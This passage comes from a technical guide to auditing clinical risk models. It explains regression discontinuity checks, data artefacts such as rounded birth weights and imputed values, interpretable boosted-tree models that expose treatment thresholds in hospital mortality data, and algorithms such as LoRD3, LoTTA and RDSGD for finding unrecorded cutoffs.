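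A related check uses an outcome that the treatment should not affect. Statins should not prevent injuries or poisoning, and Scott and colleagues found that hospital admissions for these rose by only 0.19 percentage points at the cutoff, with an interval from −1.47 to 1.86. This is reassuring only about large problems. Their mortality estimate implies a jump in deaths of about 0.65 points at the cutoff, and the interval includes hidden differences big enough to create that whole jump.

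Fake cutoffs test whether the method finds jumps where no rule exists. If the outcome also jumps at 17 and 23, the jump at 20 is probably part of an uneven curve. Testing fake cutoffs separately on each side of the real one keeps the real jump from affecting the result. The bypass finding is persuasive because nothing changes at the birthdays on either side of 80.

Tests at fake cutoffs can fail when analysts use the fuzzy formula, because it divides by the jump in treatment and there should be no jump at a fake cutoff. Scott and colleagues tried scores of 10 and 30 and got "effects" on cholesterol of +7.2 and −11.7 mmol/L, the second with an interval from −82 to +58, although the average patient's total cholesterol was below 6 mmol/L. Scott and colleagues interpreted these results as no evidence of an effect, but intervals that wide could not have revealed a problem. Testing for a jump in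 cholesterol, without dividing, would have been more useful.

None of these checks reveals a second rule at the same value. Americans become eligible for Medicare at 65, and doctors may also start to see a patient as old at that age. Both could change treatment at 65 even if patients' earlier characteristics vary smoothly across that age. Singh and Stewart describe the usual solution, a difference-in-discontinuities design, which compares the jump in two populations. Some Americans already have Medicare because of a disability, so they don't gain it at 65. If treatment jumped by two percentage points at 65 in this group and by six points among everyone else, the four-point difference would be the effect of insurance, assuming doctors' attitudes to age were the same for both groups. The distinction matters to an auditor because a model inherits the sum of the two effects, and only one of them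 may be arbitrary.

### Rounding and whole numbers

A jump in outcomes at a known cutoff can come from the way people record the measurement. Newborns under 1,500 grams often receive extra care, and a standard analysis of 202,071 births finds a gap of 0.95 percentage points in one-year mortality at that weight (standard error 0.22). But many records sit at exactly 1,500 grams, or at 1,503, which is a whole number of ounces. Hospitals that round weights may differ in equipment, and perhaps in care, from hospitals that weigh to the gram. Noack and Rothe (2023), in *Donut Regression Discontinuity Designs*, report that dropping births within 3 grams of the cutoff reduces the estimate to 0.16 points (standard error 0.28).

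A "donut" check, named for the gap it leaves around the cutoff, drops the nearest cases and estimates the effect again. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) recommends it even when nobody suspects manipulation, because those few cases usually have the most influence on the fitted lines. For the same reason, dropping them makes the estimate less accurate. Noack and Rothe calculate that dropping cases within a tenth of the bandwidth raises the bias by 41% to 63% and the standard deviation by 23% to 26%, depending on how the analyst weights the cases. A change in the estimate can therefore be partly noise. The two estimates share most of their data, so an analyst can't tell whether they differ by comparing their separate standard errors. Noack and Rothe provide a test that accounts for the overlap.

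A jump that disappears with the donut is still worth reporting in an audit. A model trained on those birth records, with their rounded weights, could learn a spike in risk at 1,500 grams that comes from the kind of hospital that rounds. The auditor would find the spike in both the outcomes and the model's score, whether or not treatment changed at that weight. Correcting for extra treatment would not remove it, because it would come from how the weights were recorded.

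Running variables in whole numbers cause a different problem, because no case lies arbitrarily close to the cutoff. Age in years jumps from 79 to 80, and the number of sources in an answer from two to three. Cattaneo and Titiunik point out that when fitting a line to such data, the effective sample size is the number of distinct values. With a cutoff at 80, a million patients aged 75 to 84 amount to ten points, five on each side.

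For years, researchers tried to allow for this by clustering their standard errors by the value of the running variable. Kolesár and Rothe (2016), in *Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs with a Discrete Running Variable*, showed that this usually makes the problem worse. They took the wages of 170,693 American men and invented a treatment that began at age 40, where wages change smoothly. They drew thousands of samples and counted how often a 95% interval included the true effect of zero. With five years of data on each side and curved lines, intervals based on standard errors clustered by age included zero only about 60% of the time, while ordinary robust intervals did so about 95% of the time. When they fitted straight lines to men of all ages in samples of 10,000, both kinds of interval almost always missed zero because the lines fitted badly.

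Kolesár and Rothe instead recommend an "honest" interval. The analyst sets a limit on how sharply the true curve can bend, works out the largest bias possible within that limit, and widens the interval to cover it. Cattaneo and Titiunik object that the analyst has to choose the limit, since estimating it from the data removes the interval's coverage guarantee. They add that setting it by hand amounts to setting the bandwidth by hand. The objection is fair, but with ten distinct ages the data cannot determine the shape of the curve under any method. Reporting the interval under several limits at least shows readers how much the conclusion depends on the assumption.

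When the running variable has few distinct values, an analyst can also skip fitting lines and compare neighbouring groups as if chance had assigned them. Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik (2024), in the second volume of *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs*, call this local randomisation and note that it often needs stronger assumptions than line-fitting. Within the window of values being compared, the running variable must make no difference to the outcome. That is plausible for a few units of a noisy blood test, but less so for a year of age at 80. Local randomisation also uses few cases. For the South African HIV programme with its cutoff at a CD4 count of 350, Cattaneo, Keele and Titiunik obtained a window from 346 to 354 with 121 patients, compared with 2,593 patients for the line-fitting method.

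*Noise-Induced Randomization in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Eckles, Ignatiadis and colleagues, 2020) uses measurement error to give the idea of chance assignment a firmer basis. Two patients with the same true CD4 count can get different readings, so measurement error alone can put them on opposite sides of the cutoff. If the analyst knows how large that error is, and it is unrelated to anything else about the patient, they can weight cases so that the two sides match in their true values. The method suits laboratory tests, but not birthdays or word counts, which have almost no measurement error.

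### How far the estimate reaches

A valid estimate applies only at the cutoff and, in a fuzzy design, only to the people whose treatment changed there. In the worked example, treatment always cuts risk by two fifths, so it lowers risk by 8 points at the cutoff blood value of 100, but by 6.4 points at 80 and 9.6 at 120. An analyst who used the cutoff estimate to reconstruct untreated risk for all patients would be wrong by 1.6 points for each treated patient at 80 or 120. The error could be much larger if the treatment helped severe cases and harmed mild ones.

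Estimating effects farther from the cutoff requires more data or more assumptions. *Treatment Effects in the Regression Discontinuity Model with Counterfactual Cutoff* (2025) adds an earlier period and a comparison group in which the treatment was unavailable. If the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends, the analyst can predict the effect at an unused cutoff. The method also allows for people changing their running variable because they expect the treatment, as when applicants reduce their income to qualify for a benefit.

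Once a hospital uses a model's score to decide whom to treat, the score becomes a running variable with a cutoff, and both may change whenever the hospital updates the model. Standard regression discontinuity then fails, because the outcomes of earlier patients affect the scores of later ones. In *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models*, Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025) recalculate the score each patient would have received under other versions of the model and threshold, and compare patients whose whole sets of scores are similar. In one simulation, the threshold for referral to a preventive programme rose from 10% to about 18% predicted risk as the clinic tried to keep referrals at 30% of patients. The method estimated that referral raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points, close to the true 24.7. It has so far worked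 only in simulations, and it requires the hospital to keep every past version of its model.

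## Reading cutoffs off an interpretable risk model

Regression discontinuity can measure a jump at 80 only if the analyst already suspects a threshold there. An analyst who does not know where to look can instead train a model whose response to each input can be graphed, then check the graphs for shapes that illness alone would not produce. Lengerich and colleagues did this with records of hospital deaths.

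### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) traces its approach to a failure in a large research project in the mid-1990s. The project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate method, which produced readable rules, had learned that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

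The rule described the records correctly, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care. A tool that used the rule to decide whom to admit could have sent them home. The researchers knew several ways to remove the asthma effect from the neural networks, such as retraining them without that input. They still decided against using the networks on patients, because they could not tell what other similar rules the networks had learned, and chose logistic regression, whose weights are readable.

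Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom died. Their new model was readable and slightly more accurate than logistic regression (0.854 against 0.843). It found the asthma effect again, along with similar effects for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had missed. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers believe that the old neural networks had also learned the chest pain effect, but nobody knew because the rule-based method had produced no rule about it.

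Asthma is a yes-or-no input, so it has no cutoff. But the age curve in the same model had small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues thought the jump at 67 might reflect retirement or a change of health insurance. The one at 86 could mean that doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it could be an artefact, since the error bars there were wider. They did not settle the cause of either jump.

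### One curve per input

The model in these studies is a generalised additive model, or GAM. It adds up one curve per input to get the log-odds of death:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

Each curve $f_j$ gives the points that an input adds at each of its values. The curves average zero across the training patients, so a positive value means the input raises a patient's risk above the baseline $\beta_0$. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. With a baseline risk of 10%, one extra point raises the risk to about 23%.

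The curve for age shows how the model's output changes with age when every other input stays the same. The model can't perfectly separate the effects of closely related inputs, and Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing one input can change the curves of the others. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, therefore advises keeping suspicious inputs in the model during the search, so that any bias appears on the graphs for those inputs.

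Statisticians traditionally fit the curves with splines, which join smooth pieces and penalise sharp bends. A spline turns a jump in the data into a slope, or misses it. Lengerich and colleagues used boosted trees instead, in a version called the explainable boosting machine. The software goes through the inputs in turn, many times over. At each turn it fits a very small tree, which splits one input at one or a few values and slightly raises or lowers the score on each side to reduce the remaining error. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, write the resulting curve as a staircase:

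$$f_j(x) = \sum_k \theta_{j,k}\,\mathbf{1}[b_{j,k} < x \le b_{j,k+1}]$$

The $b$'s are the edges of the stairs and the $\theta$'s are their heights. If many trees split at the same value, the staircase has a tall step there. If the splits are spread out, the steps are small and the curve looks almost smooth.

Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared tree-based and spline-based GAMs on intensive-care records. With trees, the risk curve for systolic blood pressure dipped near 175, 200 and 225, which they attributed to doctors treating more aggressively above those values. The spline curve showed no dips. The AUROCs were almost the same, 0.834 for the trees and 0.828 for the splines.

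### The data and the two tests

Lengerich and colleagues used the pneumonia data that produced the asthma rule. The data cover patients from 78 hospitals in 23 American states between July 1987 and December 1988. The records contain measurements from the first 48 hours in hospital, so early treatment may already have changed some of them.

The other three datasets are successive versions of MIMIC, a collection of intensive-care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-II has 24,509 stays, MIMIC-III 27,349 and MIMIC-IV 76,540. The paper describes them as spanning three decades, though it dates the oldest to the early 2000s and the newest to the 2010s. MIMIC-III includes the records in MIMIC-II, so finding a pattern in both does not confirm it independently.

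To look for jumps, the researchers take each split in a fitted curve and build a second version of the curve. This version runs in a straight line from the neighbouring split on the left to the one on the right, and is otherwise identical. They then ask which version makes the recorded deaths more probable. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if patient $i$ died and 0 otherwise, $\eta_i$ the model's log-odds for that patient, and $\tilde\eta_i$ the log-odds with the straightened curve. The test statistic is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

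$$T = \sum_i \left[\,Y_i(\eta_i - \tilde\eta_i) - \ln\frac{1+e^{\eta_i}}{1+e^{\tilde\eta_i}}\right]$$

The paper then reduces $T$ to a sum that involves only the curve under test, arguing that the model is additive. This does not follow in general for a model of log-odds, because the inputs add up in the log-odds but not in the log-probability, and the second term depends on the patient's total risk, which includes the contribution of every other input. Anyone who reimplements the test should use the full difference.

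Suppose that, for the earlier blood test, the death rate is 17.6% at every value below 100 and 13.6% at every value above it, and the fitted curve matches these rates. The neighbouring splits are at 90 and 110, with 2,000 patients spread evenly on each side of 100. The expected value of $T$ is then about 2, which makes the records roughly seven or eight times as probable under the step as under the slope. Chance typically moves $T$ by about 2 in either direction, so even with 4,000 patients the result is far from decisive.

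If the neighbouring splits were at 99 and 101, only 400 patients would lie between them, and the expected $T$ would be 0.2. Over such a short range, a step and a steep slope predict almost the same deaths, so the test is weakest where the model's splits are closest together.

The other test looks for curves that change direction. The software calculates the slope around each split, discards the zero slopes and keeps only the sign of the rest, so a long, gentle decline can count as much as a steep one. Changepoint detection then finds where a run of mostly positive signs changes to a run of mostly negative ones. A single minus in a long run of pluses is probably noise, but ten pluses followed by ten minuses suggest a real peak.

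The researchers search for humps, where risk rises and then falls, and ignore valleys. Many measurements have a healthy range in the middle, with more danger on both sides, and this produces a valley even if treatment has no effect. In the pneumonia data, for example, the creatinine curve has a valley at 1 mg/dL, which is a healthy level, and a hump at 3.5 mg/dL. Illness alone seldom makes risk peak at a moderately abnormal value, but treatment that becomes common above that value can.

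The restriction avoids many false alarms, but some cutoffs produce neither a hump nor a jump. If doctors gradually operate less on patients in their late seventies and early eighties, mortality rises faster with age. Both tests would also miss treatment that only flattens the curve.

The automated tests also came after *Death by Round Numbers and Sharp Thresholds* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2022) had described jumps and paradoxical declines in four datasets. They turn patterns that the researchers had seen on graphs into a repeatable procedure, but running them on the same records does not independently confirm those patterns.

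### What the curves showed

The table lists the main findings. Blood urea nitrogen and creatinine are waste products that build up when the kidneys fail.

| Input | Shape of the risk curve | Change across the MIMIC versions | Matching treatment records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood urea nitrogen | Pneumonia: steep rise from 30 to 40 mg/dL, then flat to 80. MIMIC-II: steep rise from 20 to 35, then flat to 100 | Rise much smaller in newer data | None shown |
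| Systolic blood pressure | Pneumonia: risk jumps up as pressure falls below 80 mmHg | Not reported | None shown |
| Age | MIMIC: risk jumps up at 50, 55, 60 and 80 | First three smoothed out, 80 remains | None shown |
| Sodium | MIMIC: risk rises above 145 mEq/L, then falls from 150 | Present in all three versions | More water and electrolyte replacement |
| Creatinine | Pneumonia: risk falls above 5 mg/dL. MIMIC-IV: risk peaks between 3 and 5, then falls sharply | Decline stronger in MIMIC-IV than in MIMIC-III | More continuous dialysis from 3 and again from 6 |

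Sodium is the most convincing case. The healthy range is 135 to 145, and 150 is a recognised marker of moderately high sodium. In MIMIC-IV, patients above 150 were more likely to receive free water, dextrose solution and half-strength saline. Patients above 155 had a lower predicted risk than patients at 145. A hospital that used this model to decide who needed treatment would repeat the mistake of the asthma rule.

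For creatinine, the treatment records show that doctors used continuous dialysis much more often above 3 mg/dL, and more often again above 6. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that wider use of dialysis could help patients with moderately raised creatinine. This is worth testing, but the curve cannot establish it, because a treatment that saves patients at 7 mg/dL may do little for patients at 3.5. The hump may also have another explanation. Patients with very high creatinine may include many with long-standing kidney failure, who were already on dialysis and came to intensive care with a less dangerous problem. They would lower the curve even if dialysis in intensive care saved nobody.

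The paper attributes the jump in risk at a blood pressure of 80 to doctors following a protocol with a threshold there, but this explanation fits poorly. One would expect such a protocol to give more help to patients below 80, which would lower their risk if it were effective. For the protocol to explain the higher mortality below 80, the extra treatment would have to be harmful, or those patients would have to receive less care. It is also uncertain whether the graph shows systolic or diastolic pressure, because the 46 inputs that Caruana and colleagues list for the same data include only diastolic.

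The pneumonia curve for blood urea nitrogen turned sharply at about 40 mg/dL for men but rose continuously from 30 to 50 for women. Lengerich and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors followed a threshold more strictly for men. Treatment records for men and women could test this, but the paper includes none.

Of the jumps, the one at age 80 most resembles the cutoff in bypass surgery. Its persistence in MIMIC-IV matters because that dataset is the largest and most recent of the three. But no treatment records support it, and the drop in bypass surgery is too small to explain a visible step in mortality.

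The researchers prefer to explain the smoother curves in the newer data by better medicine, but sample size could also contribute. MIMIC-IV has about three times as many stays as MIMIC-II, which should shrink random steps in a fitted curve by a little over 40%. The jumps at 50, 55 and 60 may therefore have disappeared partly because they were noise. An analyst could test this by drawing random samples of 24,509 stays from MIMIC-IV and checking how often jumps of that size return. The choice of inputs could matter too. The researchers kept any risk factor that appeared in at least two of the datasets, so the three models may not adjust for exactly the same factors.

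### How far to trust a step

A boosted-tree curve consists entirely of steps, so finding one proves little. Chang and colleagues, including Lengerich and Caruana, kept the real inputs of the MIMIC-II patients but replaced the recorded outcomes with ones simulated from a smooth spline model. When they trained boosted trees on this data, the blood-pressure curve still jumped at 225 and dropped at 175, although the simulated risk did neither. These are two of the three places where they had attributed dips in the real data to treatment. Doctors may still change treatment at those values, but the dips are no longer good evidence that they do.

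The way data is recorded and prepared can also produce sharp features. In MIMIC-II, the risk curve for a measure of blood oxygenation drops steeply at 332. Chang and colleagues traced this drop to missing values. Staff usually skipped the measurement in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data filled the gaps with the average, 332. As a result, many low-risk patients have that exact value.

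The pneumonia data have a similar problem with heart rate. Chen and colleagues report that 91% of patients have no recorded heart rate and are coded as zero, and that no patient has a value between 38 and 125. The model's risk curve is nevertheless flat across that range and adds 0.22 points of risk, although the range includes every normal heart rate. Patients coded as zero, most of whom probably had normal heart rates, get −0.04 points. A histogram of the input next to the risk curve would expose both problems.

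Caruana's rule of thumb is that jumps at round numbers are "almost always due to human/social/policy effects". This is a useful guide to where to look first, but the cause may be rounding, as with the birth weights, rather than a treatment cutoff. Noise can also produce a jump at a round number. In the same slides, Caruana shows a model with random noise added for privacy and asks whether 80 is really less risky than 77 and 82.

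Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that some apparent jumps may reflect sparse data. They therefore retrain the model on 100 bootstrap resamples of the records and plot how much the curve varies, so that poorly supported regions have wide bands. This helps, but the bands only show how much the curve would move with a new sample of patients, while a test for jumps needs to establish how large $T$ would be if the true curve had no jump.

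That second quantity is the null distribution, and two features of the method push $T$ upwards even when the true risk is smooth. First, if the researchers calculate $T$ on the records that trained the model, the stepped curve has an advantage because it was fitted to those deaths and the straightened version was not. Second, the search covers every split in every curve, and with 1,000 candidate splits, a test with a 5% error rate would flag about 50 by chance. The simulation by Chang and colleagues suggests a remedy. An analyst can repeatedly generate deaths from a smooth model, retrain the trees and rerun the search, then check whether the largest $T$ in the real data exceeds the largest $T$ in nearly all of the simulations.

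The bootstrap bands may also be too narrow. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value only 29% to 51% of the time. Those simulations used 1,000 records and a continuous outcome, so the figures do not carry over directly to tens of thousands of hospital stays. But Caruana and colleagues called their own error bars "pseudo-errorbars" because this kind of resampling underestimates the variance of complex models.

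Fang and colleagues propose intervals that came close to 95% coverage and were five to seven times as wide. Their theory assumes curves without jumps and does not yet cover yes-or-no outcomes such as death, so it is not well suited to finding cutoffs in a risk model. However, one of the curves in their simulations contained a step, and overall coverage stayed close to 95%.

A recent experiment separates reading a model correctly from learning something true about patients. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained several kinds of model, including explainable boosting machines, on data from a large stroke trial. They planted a flaw in each of 24 copies, such as an artificial step in the risk for age, and had GPT-6 Astra audit the models by querying their predictions. GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It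 also reported many steps that were in the models but were too small to pass the study's check, which required a jump of at least 0.25 in log-odds.

Liu and Yang then took 601 unexpected relationships the auditor had found in the unaltered models and tested them on patients who joined the trial later. Only 11% held up, compared with 6% of randomly chosen relationships. The test required statistical significance in the new patients, so some real but weak effects would fail it. The 601 also included trends and interactions as well as thresholds. Even so, most surprises in an accurate description of a risk model may be noise that the model learned. This is a good reason to repeat the search on records from another period or hospital, as Caruana also recommends.

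Treatment records can support a particular explanation better than replication can, because noise and coding errors can recur across datasets. But Lengerich and colleagues show treatment rates only for sodium and creatinine, and only in MIMIC-IV, so they have to assume that the same treatments explain the sodium curve in the older data. They also only compare the treatment and risk graphs. Where treatment jumps at a known value, a fuzzy regression discontinuity design would estimate a benefit that a clinician could judge.

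The researchers present the curves as a way to find places where treatment deserves a closer look. They do not claim to have proved cause and effect, which they say would take prospective studies in a range of medical settings. They also say that intensive care may not represent other kinds of care, and that their model of how doctors decide is simplified. They do not want hospitals to abandon scoring systems with round-number thresholds, which help staff make quick and consistent decisions under pressure.

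## Searching data for unrecorded cutoffs

Lengerich and colleagues looked for cutoffs in a model's predictions of death. An auditor with records of what doctors did can search those records for jumps, which are usually much easier to detect in decisions than in deaths.

Regression discontinuity normally starts from a "prespecified threshold", as Cattaneo and Titiunik call it. Three newer methods relax this requirement. LoRD3 searches for a jump at any value of any numerical input, LoTTA estimates where the cutoff lies on an input the analyst has chosen, and RDSGD searches for the groups of people to whom a cutoff applies.

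### How a search produces false jumps

Suppose an auditor tests for a jump at 20 values of each of 30 inputs, in records where nobody followed any cutoff. At the usual 5% significance level, about 30 of the 600 tests will show a significant jump. If the tests are independent, there is an even chance that the largest jump will be more than 3.25 standard errors from zero.

The drop in bypass surgery at age 80 is about 3.4 standard errors from zero. This is strong evidence if researchers tested only that birthday and already had reason to suspect it, because chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 1,600 tries. But in a search of 600 places without any cutoffs, chance would produce at least one gap that large about 30% of the time.

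The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here each test would use a level of 0.05/600, or about 0.00008, so a jump would have to be about 3.9 standard errors from zero. The bypass result would fail, but the treatment jump in the earlier blood-test example, at 18 standard errors, would pass.

The Bonferroni correction is often stricter than necessary because neighbouring tests share many of the same patients, so their false positives tend to occur together. Simulating the whole search on data without jumps gives a more accurate significance threshold.

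### LoRD3: searching every numerical input

*Automated Local Regression Discontinuity Design Discovery* (Herlands, McFowland and colleagues, 2018) introduces LoRD3, which uses such simulations. The method requires each person's characteristics and a record of the decision. The analyst needs outcomes only to estimate the treatment's effect afterwards.

LoRD3 first fits a smooth model, such as a low-order polynomial, that predicts treatment from the characteristics. A smooth model cannot reproduce a jump in treatment at a cutoff, so it predicts too much treatment on one side and too little on the other. LoRD3 then searches for this pattern in the residuals $r_i$, the differences between actual and predicted treatment. The researchers rule out deep neural networks for the first step because a network could learn the jump and leave no such pattern in the residuals.

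For each person in the data, LoRD3 then takes a neighbourhood of the most similar people on the numerical inputs (50 or 100 people in the experiments). It divides this neighbourhood in two with a straight cut through the centre, and tries many angles. For each cut, it compares two explanations of the residuals: that they vary around one average $\beta_0$, or that they vary around a different average on each side. If $\mu_i$ is the average on person $i$'s side and $\sigma_i^2$ is the local variance, the log-likelihood ratio is

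$$\text{LLR} = \sum_i \frac{2r_i(\mu_i - \beta_0) - \mu_i^2 + \beta_0^2}{2\sigma_i^2}$$

LoRD3 keeps the cut with the highest ratio. When the variance is the same throughout the neighbourhood, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{LLR} = \frac{n_0 n_1}{n_0 + n_1} \times \frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of people on the two sides and $d$ is the difference between their average residuals. For a jump of 50 percentage points in an evenly split neighbourhood of 100 people, the score is about 12.6. For a drop of 1.7 points, as in bypass surgery, it is about 0.06, which is indistinguishable from noise. Reaching 12.6 would take a neighbourhood of about 20,000 people, so the usual settings can find only strong cutoffs.

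A second version of the score models the odds of treatment instead, which suits yes-or-no decisions better. In simulations with such decisions, the normal version gave high scores where there was no jump, and the odds version located the real jump more accurately.

LoRD3 sets its significance threshold with the kind of simulation suggested earlier for risk curves. It repeatedly generates treatment data without jumps, searches each simulated dataset, and records the highest score. A score in the real data is significant if it exceeds 95% of these highest scores. Candidates with significant scores must also pass density and placebo checks.

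This calibration depends on how well the smooth model fits. If the true treatment curve bends more sharply than the polynomial can, the real residuals will show a pattern that the simulated ones lack, and a steep but continuous rise may be mistaken for a jump. The paper's simulations do not test a model that is too rigid, because every polynomial the researchers tried was flexible enough to fit the simulated curves apart from the jump. The results do show that LoRD3 still works when the model is too flexible.

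Herlands and colleagues also tried LoRD3 on three real datasets with known cutoffs, without giving it the cutoffs. The first covered 2,606 pupils, who received extra help if they scored below 215 on a maths test. LoRD3 searched over test score and age, and its ten best cuts all depended on test score alone and lay close to 215. The true effect of the help in this dataset was 10 points, and LoRD3's estimates ranged from 5.9 to 9.9, depending on the formula.

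The second dataset covers 44,362 students at a Canadian university that put students on probation when their first-year grades fell below a cutoff. Given four numerical inputs, the odds version of LoRD3 correctly identified first-year grades as the one with the cutoff, while the normal version also gave considerable weight to high-school results.

The estimated effects of probation were much less reliable. An earlier study found that probation lowered the four-year graduation rate by 2.0 percentage points, while LoRD3's estimates of the drop ranged from 5.6 to 29.3 points. Herlands and colleagues describe most of their estimates as similar to the earlier ones, but these graduation estimates are all much larger. It seems safer to use LoRD3 only to find a cutoff, and then measure the jump with ordinary regression discontinuity.

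The third dataset records insurance cover by age across 2.2 million emergency department visits in five American states. At the time, young people could stay on their parents' insurance until 19, or until 23 if they were full-time students. LoRD3 found jumps at 19 and at 23 years and 3 months. It also found two jumps that the researchers could not explain, one at 16 years and 10 months and another, in private insurance, at 25 years and 4 months.

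They present the unexplained jumps as possible leads for research, but the smooth model may have caused them. The model was a single cubic curve, which would bend to fit the large drops at ages 19 and 23 and could then fit the data poorly at other ages. Several other change-detection methods also detected a change near age 17, but a gradual change could trigger those too. Refitting the curve with steps at 19 and 23 would show whether the other two jumps remain.

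A discovered jump can also help correct biased estimates elsewhere, as Jakubowski, Somanchi and colleagues (2023) propose in *Exploiting Discovered Regression Discontinuities to Debias Conditioned-on-observable Estimators*.

### LoTTA: an uncertain cutoff on a known input

An auditor often knows which input matters but not exactly where the cutoff lies. Kowalska and colleagues developed LoTTA (Local Trimmed Taylor Approximation) for this situation. The auditor supplies a range of plausible cutoffs, and the method calculates how probable each one is given the records.

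LoTTA represents the treatment probability on each side of the cutoff as two connected straight lines, with a jump between the two sides. The probability must either rise or fall throughout, and the jump must be at least a minimum size that the analyst sets, 20 percentage points by default. A second model describes the outcome, with a straight line near the cutoff and a more flexible curve further away. LoTTA fits both models together, so a jump in outcomes helps locate the cutoff.

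This method produces a range of plausible cutoffs, each with its own estimate of the treatment effect, and the final interval reflects all of them. Earlier methods estimated the cutoff first and then treated it as known, which ignored uncertainty about where the cutoff is.

In the South African HIV programme, the guideline cutoff was a CD4 count of 350. Kowalska and colleagues gave every value from 300 to 400 the same initial probability and used LoTTA to estimate the cutoff used in practice, which came out at 355, with a 95% interval from 354 to 358. The table compares LoTTA's effect estimate with those from standard regression discontinuity at 350 and 355. The effect is the change in the probability of staying in care when treatment is deferred, for patients whose treatment depended on the cutoff.

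| CD4 counts included | Method and cutoff | Jump in treatment | Effect of deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 950 (6,819 patients) | Standard, 350 | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.28) | −0.64 (−0.99 to −0.29) |
| 50 to 950 | Standard, 355 | 0.26 (0.17 to 0.34) | −0.55 (−0.85 to −0.24) |
| 50 to 950 | LoTTA, 355 | 0.28 (0.20 to 0.33) | −0.56 (−0.85 to −0.38) |
| 200 to 500 (3,507 patients) | Standard, 350 | 0.09 (−0.05 to 0.22) | −0.47 (−1.43 to 0.48) |
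| 200 to 500 | Standard, 355 | 0.19 (0.05 to 0.33) | −0.47 (−1.12 to 0.17) |
| 200 to 500 | LoTTA, 355 | 0.27 (0.20 to 0.32) | −0.63 (−0.97 to −0.31) |

The paper's warning that using the wrong cutoff gives meaningless results is too strong for the larger set of records, where all three effects are similar. But in the smaller set, the standard analysis at 350 finds no clear jump in treatment, so an auditor might conclude that doctors had ignored the guideline. Using the wrong cutoff matters most in analyses that include only the patients closest to it. If the working cutoff was 355, every patient in Cattaneo, Keele and Titiunik's local randomisation window (346 to 354) was on the same side of it.

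Nobody has established why doctors would have used 355. Kowalska and colleagues mention rounding as one way a cutoff can shift, but they had no information about how clinics applied the guideline.

The lower end of LoTTA's interval for the jump, 0.20, is the minimum that the researchers set, so the analysis cannot show whether a smaller jump would also fit. The default minimum would also rule out the 9-point jump in statin prescribing and the drop in bypass surgery.

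Because the model always includes a jump, LoTTA will estimate a cutoff even where treatment only rises steeply. Kowalska and colleagues show this with data on 1,923 cancer patients, for whom guidelines recommended chemotherapy at a risk score of 26 or more. In practice, its use climbed between scores of 20 and 30. LoTTA placed most of the probability for the cutoff on scores of 25 and 26, and its estimates of the jump were concentrated near 0.20, the minimum the model allowed. When the researchers lowered the minimum to 0.10, the most likely jump was about 0.19, but values close to 0.10 remained plausible. They concluded from the shape of these results, without a formal test, that treatment probably rose steeply without a jump.

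Small jumps are also harder to locate. In simulations with 500 people and a running variable from −1 to 1, the typical error in the cutoff was 0.01 to 0.04 for a jump of 55 percentage points, and 0.02 to 0.11 for a jump of 30 points. The error was largest when the treatment had no effect, because the outcomes then contained no information about the cutoff's location.

LoTTA also assumes that everyone used the same cutoff, so it does not solve the problem that helped motivate it, the Dutch register in which each hospital could choose its own age cutoff for joint operations. An analyst might suspect multiple cutoffs after seeing several separate peaks in the results, but could not tell from them which hospital used which. LoTTA is also slow, taking more than 13 hours on an Apple M2 Pro for the larger set of HIV records. Kowalska's *LoTTA* (2025) is a free R package that implements the method.

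### RDSGD: who follows the cutoff

A cutoff that only some doctors or patients follow can look weak in the full data. Liu, Lawlor and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Detection of Causal Inference Opportunities*, address this with RDSGD (Regression Discontinuity SubGroup Discovery). It searches treatment records and patient characteristics for groups in which crossing a threshold changes treatment more than in the whole population, and it describes these groups in readable terms. The threshold can also differ between groups, as it may for the blood sugar level used to diagnose diabetes.

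*Improving Observational Causality Using Machine Learning* (Liu, 2024) explains that the search favours groups that give the most statistical power. In a fuzzy design, the precision of the estimated treatment effect depends roughly on $n j^2$, where $n$ is the number of patients and $j$ is the jump in treatment probability. Suppose crossing a threshold raises treatment by 50 percentage points for one fifth of patients and does nothing for the rest. The jump in the whole population is then 10 points, and $n j^2$ is $0.01n$. For the responsive fifth alone it is $0.2n \times 0.25 = 0.05n$, so an analyst who could identify these patients would get five times the information from a fifth of the records.

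Liu and colleagues applied RDSGD to insurance claims from over 60 million patients and, in several clinical contexts, found groups whose treatment followed thresholds more closely. They wanted to find good opportunities to estimate treatment effects, but an auditor could use the same search to find where a model is most likely to inherit a threshold. For example, an auditor could test whether doctors followed a blood urea nitrogen threshold more strictly for men than for women, as Lengerich and colleagues suspected from their risk curves.

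Searching over groups produces false findings for the same reason as searching over values. *Discovering Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) warns that comparing many candidate groups without a correction makes the usual statistical inference invalid. Choosing the group with the largest jump also tends to overstate the size of that jump. This may have happened with the general practices that Scott and colleagues selected because they followed the statin guideline. A search also cannot isolate a group if the records omit what defines it, such as where a doctor trained.

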